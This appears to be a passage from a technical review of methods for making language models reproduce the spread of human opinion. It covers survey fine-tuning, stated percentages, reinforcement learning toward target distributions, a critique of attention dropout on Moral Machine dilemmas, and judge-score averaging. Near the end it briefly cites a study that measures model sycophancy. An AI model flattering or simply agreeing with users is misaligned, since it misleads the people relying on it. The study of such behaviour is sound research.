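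The model also improved on topics it wasn't trained on. Jo trained it on one of eight topics at a time, such as religion or the environment, tested it on the others, and found an improvement in all but one of the pairings. That could be only because the model became less confident, since training on any divisive topic would teach an overconfident model to spread its answers. But the gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions, or from technology companies to the use of technology in daily life, which is better evidence that the model learned something about opinion.

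After training on the opinion surveys, the model was also less certain and less accurate on almost all of the 15 subjects shown from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that training on the answer letters in the surveys made the model less sure of answer letters in general. The drop in certainty fits that explanation, but a loss of confidence alone wouldn't have lowered accuracy.

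Training on free-text answers was harder. Jo used questions from the game show Family Feud, which asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. The total variation distance on new questions fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. For a fifth of those questions, the trained model still gave no answer that matched any of the people's answers. Its MMLU scores improved this time, but it cut off about one in three short stories early and told jokes without the punchline.

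The kidney study shows another limit. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on each person's first 30 decisions and tested them on the last 10. By the single-annotation argument, training on individual decisions also steers a model towards the human split. When people had to choose a patient, training raised the best model's accuracy on the test decisions from 58% to 77%. When they could also flip a coin, it rose from 45% to 66%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data, without a language model, did about as well, reaching 78% and 64%.

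The trained models had learned to choose the coin but, as described earlier, mostly in the wrong cases. Their error rates should be compared with those of a model that chooses the coin at random. If people choose the coin in a quarter of cases, for example, 75% of that model's coin choices will fall in cases where people chose a patient. People also chose the coin at a fairly steady rate across the 14 kidney choices, which fits the idea that hesitation depends more on the person than on the case. If so, a model given only the two patients' details can't predict hesitation well, however much it is trained. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training directly on the distribution of human choices. That would remove some sampling noise but wouldn't supply the missing information about the person.

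### Asking the model to state the split

A researcher can ask a model what share of people would give each answer, instead of changing how it samples. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared four ways of getting a distribution from a model: reading the probabilities of the answer letters directly, reading them after temperature scaling, having the model write a string of 30 letters as if drawing from the population, and having it state percentages. The questions covered American politics, attitudes in different countries and interest in 235 books, and the model had to predict how a particular group, such as Republicans or women, would answer.

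The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answers. An even split scored 0.363.

| Model | Raw probabilities | After temperature scaling | String of 30 letters | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
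| Claude Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

The raw probabilities were worse than an even split for all three models that had them. For the two GPT models, temperature scaling brought the distance well below 0.363, the distance for an even split. Just moving the probabilities closer to an even split would not be expected to do that, so the models' scores did contain information about opinion. Llama's distance stayed above 0.363. A very high temperature would have brought it close to 0.363, so the temperature chosen for Llama can't have been the best one for this measure.

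Every model came closest to the true split when it stated percentages. The comparison with strings of letters is slightly unfair, because even 30 random draws from the true split would be 0.115 away from it by chance. In half of the conditions behind these averages, the prompt included the group's real answers to five similar questions. Without those examples, the models relied on stereotypes. When imitating Democrats, they estimated that 13% were very unlikely to read a given book, compared with 33% of the Democrats surveyed.

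Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess the percentages. On the politics and book questions, the human guesses were 0.250 away from the truth, and GPT-4's were 0.204 away. The researchers don't find this reassuring, because people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses. Even so, the later paper *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages throughout because of this comparison.

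### Why models can't draw from a split they can state

A model that can state a distribution may still fail to sample from it when told to. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for a single draw from a given distribution, including some that pointed out the model's bias and one that took it through a sampling algorithm step by step. The average distance between its answers and the target was 0.43 to 0.52, compared with 0.03 for two prompts that asked for the whole distribution.

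The prompt contained the target distribution, so the 0.03 result shows only that the model can repeat it. The survey comparison described earlier does test the model's knowledge, and there the stated split did better than the pooled answers of 100 personas. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, the stated split had a distance of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the pooled answers, so poor knowledge of a question is no reason to go back to sampling.

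Step-by-step instructions fail because they call for a random number, which the model has to produce itself. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the full distribution of such choices in 15 pairs of models and found it more uneven after instruction tuning in every pair. In reasoning transcripts from *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models describe an "internal random number generator" and then report the number it supposedly produced. The model has no such generator, and if it gives 42 most of the probability, the sampling software will mostly return 42.

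To fix this, Meister and colleagues recommend having a program draw the answers. In the running example, a model with an accurate estimate of the split would give 70% for A and 30% for B, and the program would draw answers with those probabilities. One call to the model is enough to simulate any number of respondents, and the mix of answers will differ from the stated split only by sampling error. The uncertainty also varies by question, since the model gives a new split each time. If the stated split is wrong, though, every answer is drawn with the wrong probabilities.

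*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) leaves more of the work to the model. The experiment is based on a game in which players need to be unpredictable. The model chooses whether to request a random number, which numbers stand for which action, and whether to follow the result. Each of these steps can go wrong. Most of the invalid replies were cut off or ended with an incorrectly formatted request for a number.

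### Training the gap away

An outside program helps little when the model has to vary its own answers in ordinary conversation. In one family of open models that Jang and colleagues tested, the average distance from the target distribution grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 at the end. They suggested that developers score groups of answers together, because a model rewarded for each answer separately does best by repeating the highest-scoring one.

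Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, put a version of this into practice with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the original model gave heads a probability of 68%. The researchers used a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same prompt many times, here 64, and each answer becomes more or less probable depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. Giving the whole group one score for matching the target teaches the model nothing, because every answer then equals the average. They therefore gave each answer *x* its own reward:

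2 × (target probability of *x* − share of the other answers that are *x*)

Suppose the target is 70/30 and the model returns A 63 times and B once. Each A has a reward of 2 × (0.70 − 62/63), or about −0.57, and the B has a reward of 2 × 0.30, or 0.60. Training makes B more probable, and this effect weakens as the model's shares of A and B approach the target. Arabi and colleagues prove that the average update reduces the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target, apart from a small bias that shrinks as the groups of answers get larger.

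They tested the model on 100 targets from five families of distributions that it hadn't met in training. Their measure, excess distance, is the total variation distance minus what a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. The new method reduced it from 0.589 to 0.376. Choosing the best temperature for each target, with full knowledge of the target, reduced it only to 0.478. Ordinary supervised training on the target probabilities reduced it to 0.406, but lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 0.51 to 0.28. The new method raised that score slightly. Stated probabilities didn't help, because this small model could name the distribution but wrote out lists that were on average 0.71 away from it. Stating probabilities works for a large model and a few survey options, but not for every model and every distribution.

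In a second experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on two kinds of prompts. One kind gave the real percentages of people in a country who chose each answer to an opinion question, and the other gave the colours of balls in an urn. Each prompt asked for one draw. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance on new prompts of both kinds, and 61% to 72% on a task about book preferences that the model had never seen. These results show that a model can learn to follow a split it is given, which doesn't require knowing what people think.

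A variant without the percentages comes closer to that. The model had to infer the distribution from the context, such as the respondent's country, and training still removed 56% to 69% of the excess distance. The combined figure covers opinion questions and urn questions, and the model can answer the latter by counting balls, without knowing anything about people. The main results also don't compare the model with an even split across the answers, so some of the gain on opinion questions could come from the model simply spreading its probability more evenly. This second round of training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

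## An experiment with dropout on moral dilemmas

Unlike temperature, attention dropout adds randomness while the model is still processing the question, so it can change which answer is most probable. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) tried it on 32 open models that had to decide whom a self-driving car should kill. At the higher of two dropout settings, 24 of the models moved closer to human preferences. But most of the 32 started out farther from human preferences than random answers would be, so a loss of confidence could explain much of the gain, though a few of the results need another explanation.

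### How attention dropout works

Language models relate the words of a text to each other through a step called attention. For each token, the model calculates weights that add up to 1 and determine how much that token and each earlier one contribute to the next computation. The model repeats this step in many successive layers, each with several sets of weights.

Dropout sets each weight to zero with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate. Standard software then divides the remaining weights by one minus the rate, which keeps each weight the same on average. Suppose three words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the dropout rate is 0.1. If a run sets the second weight to zero, the weights become 0.67, 0 and 0.11. The software chooses a new random pattern of zeros, called a mask, on every run, so the same question can produce different scores.

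Developers normally use dropout only during training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few connections. Leaving it on afterwards has a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian would consider many possible sets of learned parameters rather than just one, and give more credence to those that fit the training data better. Gal and Ghahramani's Monte Carlo dropout (2016) treats the network with each mask applied as one plausible version of the model. The user runs the same question through the network under many masks and averages the probabilities.

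Suppose a network gives answer A a probability of 90% under half of the dropout masks and 10% under the other half. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but the version of the network under each mask is fairly confident, with an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the answer and the version of the network, which measures how much the versions disagree. If every version gave 50%, the average would be the same but the mutual information would be zero. High mutual information suggests that the network hasn't learned enough to settle the question, while low mutual information with an average near 50% suggests that the question itself is open, given what the network has learned.

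Reading the dilemma experiment this way faces two obstacles. First, the theory is about networks trained with dropout, and Kwon and colleagues used published models without saying whether their developers had trained them with it. Second, differences between versions of a network are not the same as disagreement between people, since every version of a well-trained network could predict that 70% of people choose A.

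Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, describe attention dropout as random noise that makes a model less accurate. They used dropout to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal state whether its answer is correct. They gave models easy science and common-sense questions with dropout on, trained the probe on the results, and applied it to the models with dropout off. Its confidence estimates on hard questions were better calibrated than those of a probe trained without dropout. The internal effects of dropout therefore have something in common with real uncertainty. But Hager and colleagues used the noisy model only to train the probe, and didn't treat its answers as improvements.

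### The nine human preferences

The human judgements in the comparison come from the Moral Machine survey, which collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*). In each dilemma, respondents chose between two groups of one to five characters. Most dilemmas focused on one of six contrasts between the groups, such as young versus old. The survey also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

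The researchers summarised the answers as nine average marginal component effects. Each effect is the probability that characters with one attribute are spared, minus the probability for characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else that varied. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no preference. The effect for age is 0.49, which in a plain choice between a young and an old group would mean saving the young about 75% of the time. Paulo and colleagues list all nine effects.

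| Preference | Human effect |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| Law-abiding over jaywalking | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

These figures are averages over people who chose to visit a website, and Awad and colleagues warn that the sample may not represent any country's population. Preferences also varied between cultures. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere, and much stronger in Latin America and countries with French influence. A model could therefore match the worldwide average without matching any one country. Some of the preferences also shrink when people can choose equal treatment,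 as described earlier.

An average effect also doesn't show which dilemmas a model is uncertain about. A model has an effect of 0.5 for age if it saves the young group with a probability of 75% in every dilemma. It has the same effect if it always saves the young group in three quarters of the dilemmas and always saves the old group in the rest, depending on the other details. A model like the second, which never answers at random, can match the human list of effects, so a match doesn't show that a model is uncertain where people disagree.

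### What the experiment did and found

Kwon and colleagues built on a text version of the survey, in which a model is given descriptions of two cases and replies with "Case 1" or "Case 2". *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) had already tested 52 models this way and found that many showed stronger preferences than people do. Kwon and colleagues tested 32 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Vicuna families, ranging from half a billion to 70 billion parameters, with dropout rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.1.

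The study had two parts. In the first, each model gave written answers to 10,000 random dilemmas that mixed the nine features. The researchers calculated the model's nine effects and measured their Euclidean distance from the human effects. In the second, they used 9,000 dilemmas, 1,000 for each feature, and read the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" instead of collecting answers. The entropy results come from this second part.

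At a dropout rate of 0.1, the distance from people fell for 24 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. At 0.05, it fell for 26 and rose for six, but most of the changes were very small. We calculate that the average distance over all 32 models was 1.30 without dropout, 1.26 at a rate of 0.05 and 1.16 at 0.1. The table shows the models with the largest changes and some others discussed below.

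| Model | No dropout | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.660 | 1.436 | 1.163 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.796 | 1.733 | 1.335 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.301 | 1.189 | 0.964 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.686 | 0.631 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.170 | 1.262 | 1.291 |

Qwen3-1.7B improved the most, and Llama-3.2-1B got worse at both dropout rates. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models were the closest to people before and after dropout. The published distances have no margins of error, so some of the smallest changes may be due to chance.

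Without dropout, confidence varied much more from one model to another than from one moral question to another. Gemma models were mostly very confident and Llama models less so, whatever the dilemma was about. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are almost indifferent about whether the car swerves, while most of the models were about equally confident on both questions. To match people, a method would have to reduce a model's confidence about swerving far more than its confidence about numbers of lives, so reducing confidence uniformly would not work.

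Kwon and colleagues checked whether the gains depended on the wording by replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "Option A" and "Option B". They report that the gains largely persisted. With the new wording, Llama-3.2-3B's distance fell by 0.11, compared with 0.28 before, and Qwen2.5-3B's fell by 0.53. They give 0.29 as the earlier figure for Qwen2.5-3B, but their table of results has 0.50. The check shows that the effect isn't limited to one pair of labels, but it can't separate better judgement from a loss of confidence, which would also persist if the labels changed.

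The researchers write that dropout doesn't guarantee better agreement with human preferences, and that it can make agreement worse on particular questions, such as those about age and species. They would prefer models to learn uncertainty from their training data instead of having it added when they answer. They also warn that more varied decisions could be dangerous when the stakes are high, and leave open whether machines should copy human moral judgements at all.

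We would expect the losses on age and species if dropout weakened all preferences alike. People's preferences for humans over pets and for the young are among their strongest, so a model's preferences are less likely to be stronger than people's there. Weakening a preference that is no stronger than people's moves it further from theirs.

### Comparing the models with a coin

A coin-flipper has no preferences, so all nine of its effects are zero. Its distance from people is therefore the square root of the sum of the nine squared human effects, which is √1.135, or about 1.07.

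Of the 32 models, 22 started farther from human judgement than the coin, and 21 of those were still farther away at a dropout rate of 0.1. The average distance at that rate was 1.16, also above the coin's, so replacing every model with a coin would have given a better average score than using dropout.

The exact figure for the coin depends on which human effects the researchers used. Awad and colleagues reported the effect of saving more lives separately for one, two, three and four extra people, so several values are possible. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto put the effect at 0.6 to 0.7 instead of 0.51. With 0.7, the coin's distance would be 1.17. All 22 models would still start farther away than the coin, one of them only barely, and 19 would remain farther away at a dropout rate of 0.1, so the conclusion is much the same with either value. An earlier release of the files behind the test, *Data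 and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), may contain the value used.

Shrinkage multiplies all of a model's preferences by the same factor between 0 and 1. If a model is farther from people than a coin is, any amount of shrinkage brings it closer, and the right amount can bring it to any distance between its original one and the coin's. Of the 22 models that started farther from people than the coin, 15 improved at a dropout rate of 0.1, but 14 of these were still farther away than the coin. Shrinkage alone could have produced the entire gain for those 14, even if their preferences had nothing in common with people's. The other model, Phi-4-mini, ended closer than the coin, at a distance of 0.964. Shrinkage alone could bring it that close only if its preferences already pointed roughly the same way as people's, at an angle of no more than about 65 degrees.

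These 15 models account for 78% of the total reduction in distance among the models that improved. Most of the main result would therefore look the same if dropout had only made the models less confident in all their answers, though this doesn't prove that shrinkage was the cause.

### How the sampling settings exaggerated preferences

The models in the first part of the study may have looked more overconfident than they were. According to their appendix, Kwon and colleagues sampled the written answers at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7, which makes a model give its most probable answer more often than it would if sampled from its unadjusted probabilities. For the Llama and Qwen models, which made up 18 of the 32, they combined a temperature of 0.6 with top-p sampling at a threshold of 90%, which discards unlikely tokens.

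Suppose one of these models gives "1" a probability of 80% and "2" a probability of 20%. A temperature of 0.6 changes the odds from 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1, which raises the probability of "1" to about 91%. If the software applies temperature before top-p, as is common, "1" passes the 90% threshold by itself, so the software discards "2" and the model answers "Case 1" every time. By our arithmetic, any preference above about 79% becomes a certainty. For the other 14 models, which had a temperature of 0.7 and no top-p cutoff, 80% becomes about 88%.

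Dropout partly undoes this. If it makes the probability of "1" vary around 80% from run to run, that probability sometimes falls low enough for the model to answer "2" as well. Setting the temperature to 1 and turning off top-p would bring back "2" without dropout, so some of the gain may come from correcting an exaggeration that the sampling settings introduced.

### The mutual-information argument

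Kwon and colleagues have an argument that dropout does more than blur the answers, based on three quantities from the second part of the study. If *p* is the model's probability for "Case 1" in a dilemma, and E means the average over dilemmas, then

total entropy = *H*(E[*p*])

conditional entropy = E[*H*(*p*)]

mutual information = *H*(E[*p*]) − E[*H*(*p*)]

where *H* is the entropy of a two-way choice. Conditional entropy is how uncertain the model is in a typical dilemma. Total entropy is how evenly it divides its answers between "Case 1" and "Case 2" over the whole set. The researchers interpret the difference as a measure of how much the model's choice depends on the dilemma.

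The average here runs over dilemmas, so this differs from the mutual information of Monte Carlo dropout, although the formula looks the same. Monte Carlo dropout averages over different masks for one question, and the result measures disagreement between versions of the network.

With more dropout, total entropy and mutual information both rose by far more than chance would explain, while conditional entropy hardly changed. Models with larger increases in mutual information also tended to move closer to human judgement, but neither of the other two quantities was significantly linked to the change in distance. Kwon and colleagues conclude that mutual information drives the improvement. If a model's choices had come to depend more on the details of each dilemma, that would be good evidence that the improvement was not just a loss of confidence.

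But noise can produce the same pattern without any greater sensitivity to the dilemmas. For example, a model might give "Case 1" a probability of 90% no matter what the dilemma contains, so its mutual information is zero. If dropout flips that probability to 10% in a random fifth of the dilemmas, the average probability becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The first two rows of the table show how the three quantities change.

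| Invented model | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| One random mask per dilemma | 0.827 | 0.469 | 0.358 |
| Average over many masks per dilemma | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0 |

Total entropy and mutual information rise while conditional entropy stays the same, as in the experiment. The formula counts the random flips as dependence on the dilemma because each flip happens to land on a particular dilemma. The remedy is to run every dilemma under many masks and average its probabilities before calculating these quantities, as in the last row. Every dilemma then has a probability of 74%, and the false mutual information disappears.

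Kwon and colleagues seem to have used a single mask per dilemma. The paper defines its averages as averages over dilemmas and doesn't mention averaging over masks. The entropy of averaged probabilities is never lower than the average of their entropies, and is higher whenever the probabilities differ, so averaging over masks would probably have raised conditional entropy, which didn't change. The code they released could confirm this.

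The same flips would also shrink the model's preferences. Reversing a random share *f* of choices changes a character's probability of being spared from *p* to *f* + (1 − 2*f*)*p*, which multiplies every difference between two such probabilities by 1 − 2*f*. Reversing a fifth of choices, for example, multiplies all nine effects by 0.6. A model that dropout disturbs more easily would then show both a larger rise in apparent mutual information and a larger fall in distance, provided its preferences were too strong to begin with. We should therefore expect noise alone to produce a link between the two across models.

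A more favourable explanation is that dropout may have weakened the model's habit of picking one label, so the details of the dilemma had more influence on its choice. If the dilemmas are balanced so that neither case is usually better by human standards, a model with no bias towards either label should choose "Case 1" about half the time, which gives a total entropy of 1 bit. A lower value would then indicate a habit of picking one label. Weakening that habit would be a real improvement, and it would produce the same three results. Rerunning each dilemma with the order of the cases reversed would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that responds to the content should change its label when the cases swap places.

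Even if the mutual information were real, it wouldn't show that the model's answers agree with people's. The answers would depend on the dilemma just as much if the model always killed the larger group as if it always saved it.

### The human evaluation

Kwon and colleagues also compared the model with the largest gain, Qwen3-1.7B, directly with people. Three people judged 100 question-and-answer pairs without knowing which answers came from the version with dropout. The mean squared error between the model's choices and the people's average choices fell from 0.369 without dropout to 0.263 at a dropout rate of 0.1.

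That is a sizeable drop, but 0.263 is still a poor result. A system that always gave both cases a probability of 50% would have an error of at most 0.25, because the average of people's choices is always within 0.5 of one half. If the researchers scored the model's probabilities, Qwen3-1.7B did worse than such a system both with and without dropout.

The paper doesn't specify whether the model's answers were scored as probabilities or single choices, which affects the comparison with a coin. A coin flip choosing one case each time would have a higher expected error than a stated 50%. With three people, its error would be about 0.28 on questions that divided them two to one, and 0.5 on questions where they agreed. If the model's answers were scored as single choices, its error of 0.263 would be lower than the coin's, which would suggest some real knowledge. But the evaluation covers only one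 model, selected for its large gain on the main test, and gives no margin of error.

### Changes that shrinkage can't explain

The results for Qwen3-8B are the clearest sign that dropout did more than shrink preferences. Without dropout, this model tended to save the smaller group, the opposite of what people prefer. At a dropout rate of 0.1, it favoured saving the larger group. Shrinkage can only weaken a preference until it disappears, so it can't explain this reversal.

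It is less clear that the reversal reflects better moral judgement. The prompt asks which case is better, and each case names the people who will die before the people who will be spared. A model that misread the question and picked the case that begins with the larger group would appear to favour more deaths. If dropout disrupted a habit like that, the model would agree with people more often because it had stopped misreading the question, not because it had become suitably unsure. The other changes the researchers describe in Qwen3-8B, weaker biases about fitness, gender and social status, are consistent with shrinkage. Even with all these changes, the model's distance from human judgement was 1.335, which is larger than the distance for a coin flip.

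The models that got worse also show that dropout does more than shrink preferences. Of the 22 models that started farther from people than a coin flip, six moved even farther away at a dropout rate of 0.1, which shrinkage alone could not have caused. Some of these changes are tiny, but Llama-3.2-1B moved from 1.170 to 1.291. Dropout must have moved it away from people by changing the relative strength of its preferences or making some of them stronger.

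The two 70-billion-parameter models are the most interesting cases because their preferences were already much closer to people's than a coin flip would be, and dropout still brought them closer. Llama-3.1-70B's distance from people's preferences fell from 0.703 to 0.550, and Llama-3-70B's fell from 0.686 to 0.522. Answering entirely by coin flip would have made both much worse, so an even split can't explain these gains as it can for the weaker models.

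But a smaller amount of shrinkage could still explain the improvement. If every effect in a model were 1.66 times as strong as in people, the model would also be 0.70 away from them, purely because of overconfidence. Randomly reversing about 4% of its choices would bring it to 0.55. The real Llama-3.1-70B won't have matched people's priorities so exactly. By our arithmetic, its starting distance of 0.703 means that the angle between its preferences and people's was at most 41 degrees. Shrinkage alone could have reduced the distance to 0.550 if that angle was 31 degrees or less. If it was larger, dropout must also have improved the model's priorities. Kwon and colleagues attribute this model's gain mainly to reduced overconfidence, which is consistent with shrinkage alone.

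### Comparisons that would settle the question

The simplest missing comparison is the angle between each model's preferences and people's, with and without dropout. It would have required no further experiments, because the researchers already had the nine effects for every model. If the distances fell but the angles stayed the same, dropout only weakened the preferences. If the angles also became consistently smaller, by more than the chance variation between runs, dropout brought the models' priorities closer to people's as well. The angles would be most useful model by model, because an average over all 32 could hide the difference between Qwen3-8B, where dropout reversed a wrong preference, and Llama-3.2-1B, where it moved the model farther from people.

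The other missing comparison is with a higher temperature. Kwon and colleagues could have turned dropout off and raised each model's temperature until its nine effects, taken together, were as weak as with dropout. The top-p cutoff would have to be off too. If temperature brought the models as close to people as dropout did, dropout would have no advantage to justify needing access to the inside of the model and possibly making it less accurate at other tasks. If dropout still brought them closer, the extra gain would have to come from something other than weaker preferences. Matching the models on conditional entropy wouldn't work, because dropout hardly changed it, so the matched temperature would be almost the same as the original.

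## Sampling many times and combining the answers

Software can ask a model the same question many times and return only the average or the most common answer, so the user doesn't see the random variation between individual answers. Averaging shows how strongly the model favours an answer, which its greedy answer doesn't show, and often brings models' scores closer to people's. Majority voting also reduces chance variation, but it discards minority views. Neither method can correct an error that all the samples share.

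### What an average recovers

Greedy decoding returns answer A whether the model gives it a probability of 52% or 90%. If we sample many times at a temperature of 1, A comes up about 52% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, so we can tell that the model is almost undecided in the first.

The number of samples limits how precise the frequencies are. If the model gives A with probability *q*, the standard error of the frequency over *n* samples, which is its typical distance from *q*, is

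√(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

When *q* is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.11 for 20 samples and 0.05 for 100. Twenty samples per question are usually enough to tell 52% from 90%, but by our arithmetic it takes about 300 to tell 52% from 60% reliably. A higher temperature can make two questions harder to tell apart. At a temperature of 2, the 90% falls to 75% while the 52% barely moves.

If a share *p* of people choose A, the expected squared difference between that share and the model's frequency is

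(*q* − *p*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) / *n*

More samples reduce only the second term. In the running example, where the model gives A 98% and 70% of people choose it, the greedy answer counts as 100% and has a squared error of 0.090. A single random answer has a larger error, 0.098. Averaging two or more random answers gives a smaller error than the greedy answer, but the error stays above 0.078 however many samples the software draws.

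Software that can read the model's probabilities can calculate the same average directly, without drawing random answers and with no sampling error. The benefit therefore comes from having a graded output instead of just A or B. This fits Bröcker's proof that noise can't raise resolution, because the information was already in the probabilities and taking only the greedy answer discards it.

Sampling is still necessary when a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, or when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the second case, the answer's probabilities depend on that reasoning. Suppose greedy decoding follows a line of reasoning that leads to A, but 60% of the lines the model might write lead to B. The probabilities after the greedy reasoning would strongly favour A, and only repeated runs would reveal that B is more likely overall. Runs can differ because of temperature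 or because each uses a different dropout mask, as in Monte Carlo dropout.

### Expected scores from model judges

Developers often use a model as a judge to score other models' answers, because this is cheaper and faster than asking people. A judge that scores from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score. Greedy decoding returns the most likely score. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

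Suppose a judge gives one response a 7 with 60% probability and an 8 with 40%, and gives another a 7 with 60% probability and a 6 with 40%. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6, which puts the first ahead.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on pairs of responses where people had judged which was better or checked that judgement. They tested four judges in several formats and read the probabilities directly rather than sampling scores. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, for judges that scored each response separately without writing reasoning first.

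| Judge | Accuracy, most likely score | Accuracy, expected score | Pairs tied on most likely score | Accuracy of expected score on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Ties explain almost all of the difference. Where the most likely scores weren't tied, they were about as accurate as the expected scores. Diluted confidence can't account for the gain, because breaking the ties by coin flip would be right half the time and so score no higher than leaving them as ties.

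Results on a finer scale also support this explanation. When the judges scored from 1 to 99, rounding GPT-4o's expected score to a whole number produced ties on only 3% of pairs and lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 86.5%. Using the most likely score was still the least accurate method, at 81.7%.

The gains were especially large on maths and programming problems, where Llama's accuracy rose from 64.8% to 81.9%. Those problems have correct answers, so this part of the gain is little evidence of improvement on matters of taste. On the second test, MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on pairs where all the human judges agreed. A higher score shows that a model judge is better at picking the response people prefer, but not that it can identify the pairs people disagree on.

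A separate test of disagreement used 1,000 responses that several people had rated on five qualities. For helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the judges' scores were somewhat more spread out on responses where people's ratings were too, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.36. For complexity and verbosity, there was no correlation. On all five qualities, the judge's whole distribution of scores was closer to the distribution of human ratings than its most likely score was. GPT-4o's distance from the human ratings on complexity, for example, fell from 0.211 to 0.199. Because the judges' spread was unrelated to human disagreement on complexity and verbosity, the gains on those two qualities look like the benefit that almost any moderate spread would bring.

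Having a judge write an explanation before scoring made its scores less spread out. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039. Llama's accuracy with expected scores fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. They generated only one explanation per judgement, so they didn't test whether averaging over many would reverse the loss. Explanations did help the smaller judges when they compared two responses directly instead of scoring each one.

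Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) averaged over repeated explanations in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B grade responses from 1 to 5, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling, and measured the correlation with human scores.

| Way of combining | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one run | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| Most common of five scores | 0.647 | 0.625 |
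| Median of five scores | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Mean of five scores | 0.666 | 0.641 |

Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the mean's advantage to its finer scale, since a judge whose samples are split evenly between 4 and 5 gets a score of 4.5. The table suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because the most common score also did better than the greedy one, and both are whole numbers. Switching from the greedy score to the most common one accounted for about two fifths of GPT-4o's total gain and two thirds of Llama's.

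The gains are modest, and the correlations were published without margins of error. Without the scoring criteria in the prompt, Llama's most common score correlated slightly less with people's scores than its greedy score did (0.519 against 0.524). Removing the criteria also lowered the correlation for GPT-4o's mean score from 0.666 to 0.591, a drop larger than the gain from averaging.

Results can also depend on the measure of agreement. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared expected and most likely scores from Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The expected score agreed with human preferences more often (62.7% against 60.4%), but its rank correlation with human judgements was lower (0.67 against 0.70).

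### When averaging changes almost nothing

A judge's individual scores can become much noisier without changing how it ranks the responses. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a judge to measure sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them. They had a model rewrite its answers to be more or less sycophantic, and the judge scored the results from −10 to +10. To check the judge's stability, they had it score 30 responses from three levels (strongly rejecting, neutral and strongly sycophantic), each five times at each of three temperatures.

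| Temperature | Average standard deviation of a response's five scores | Rank correlation of mean scores with intended level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.884 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.893 |
| 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.881 |

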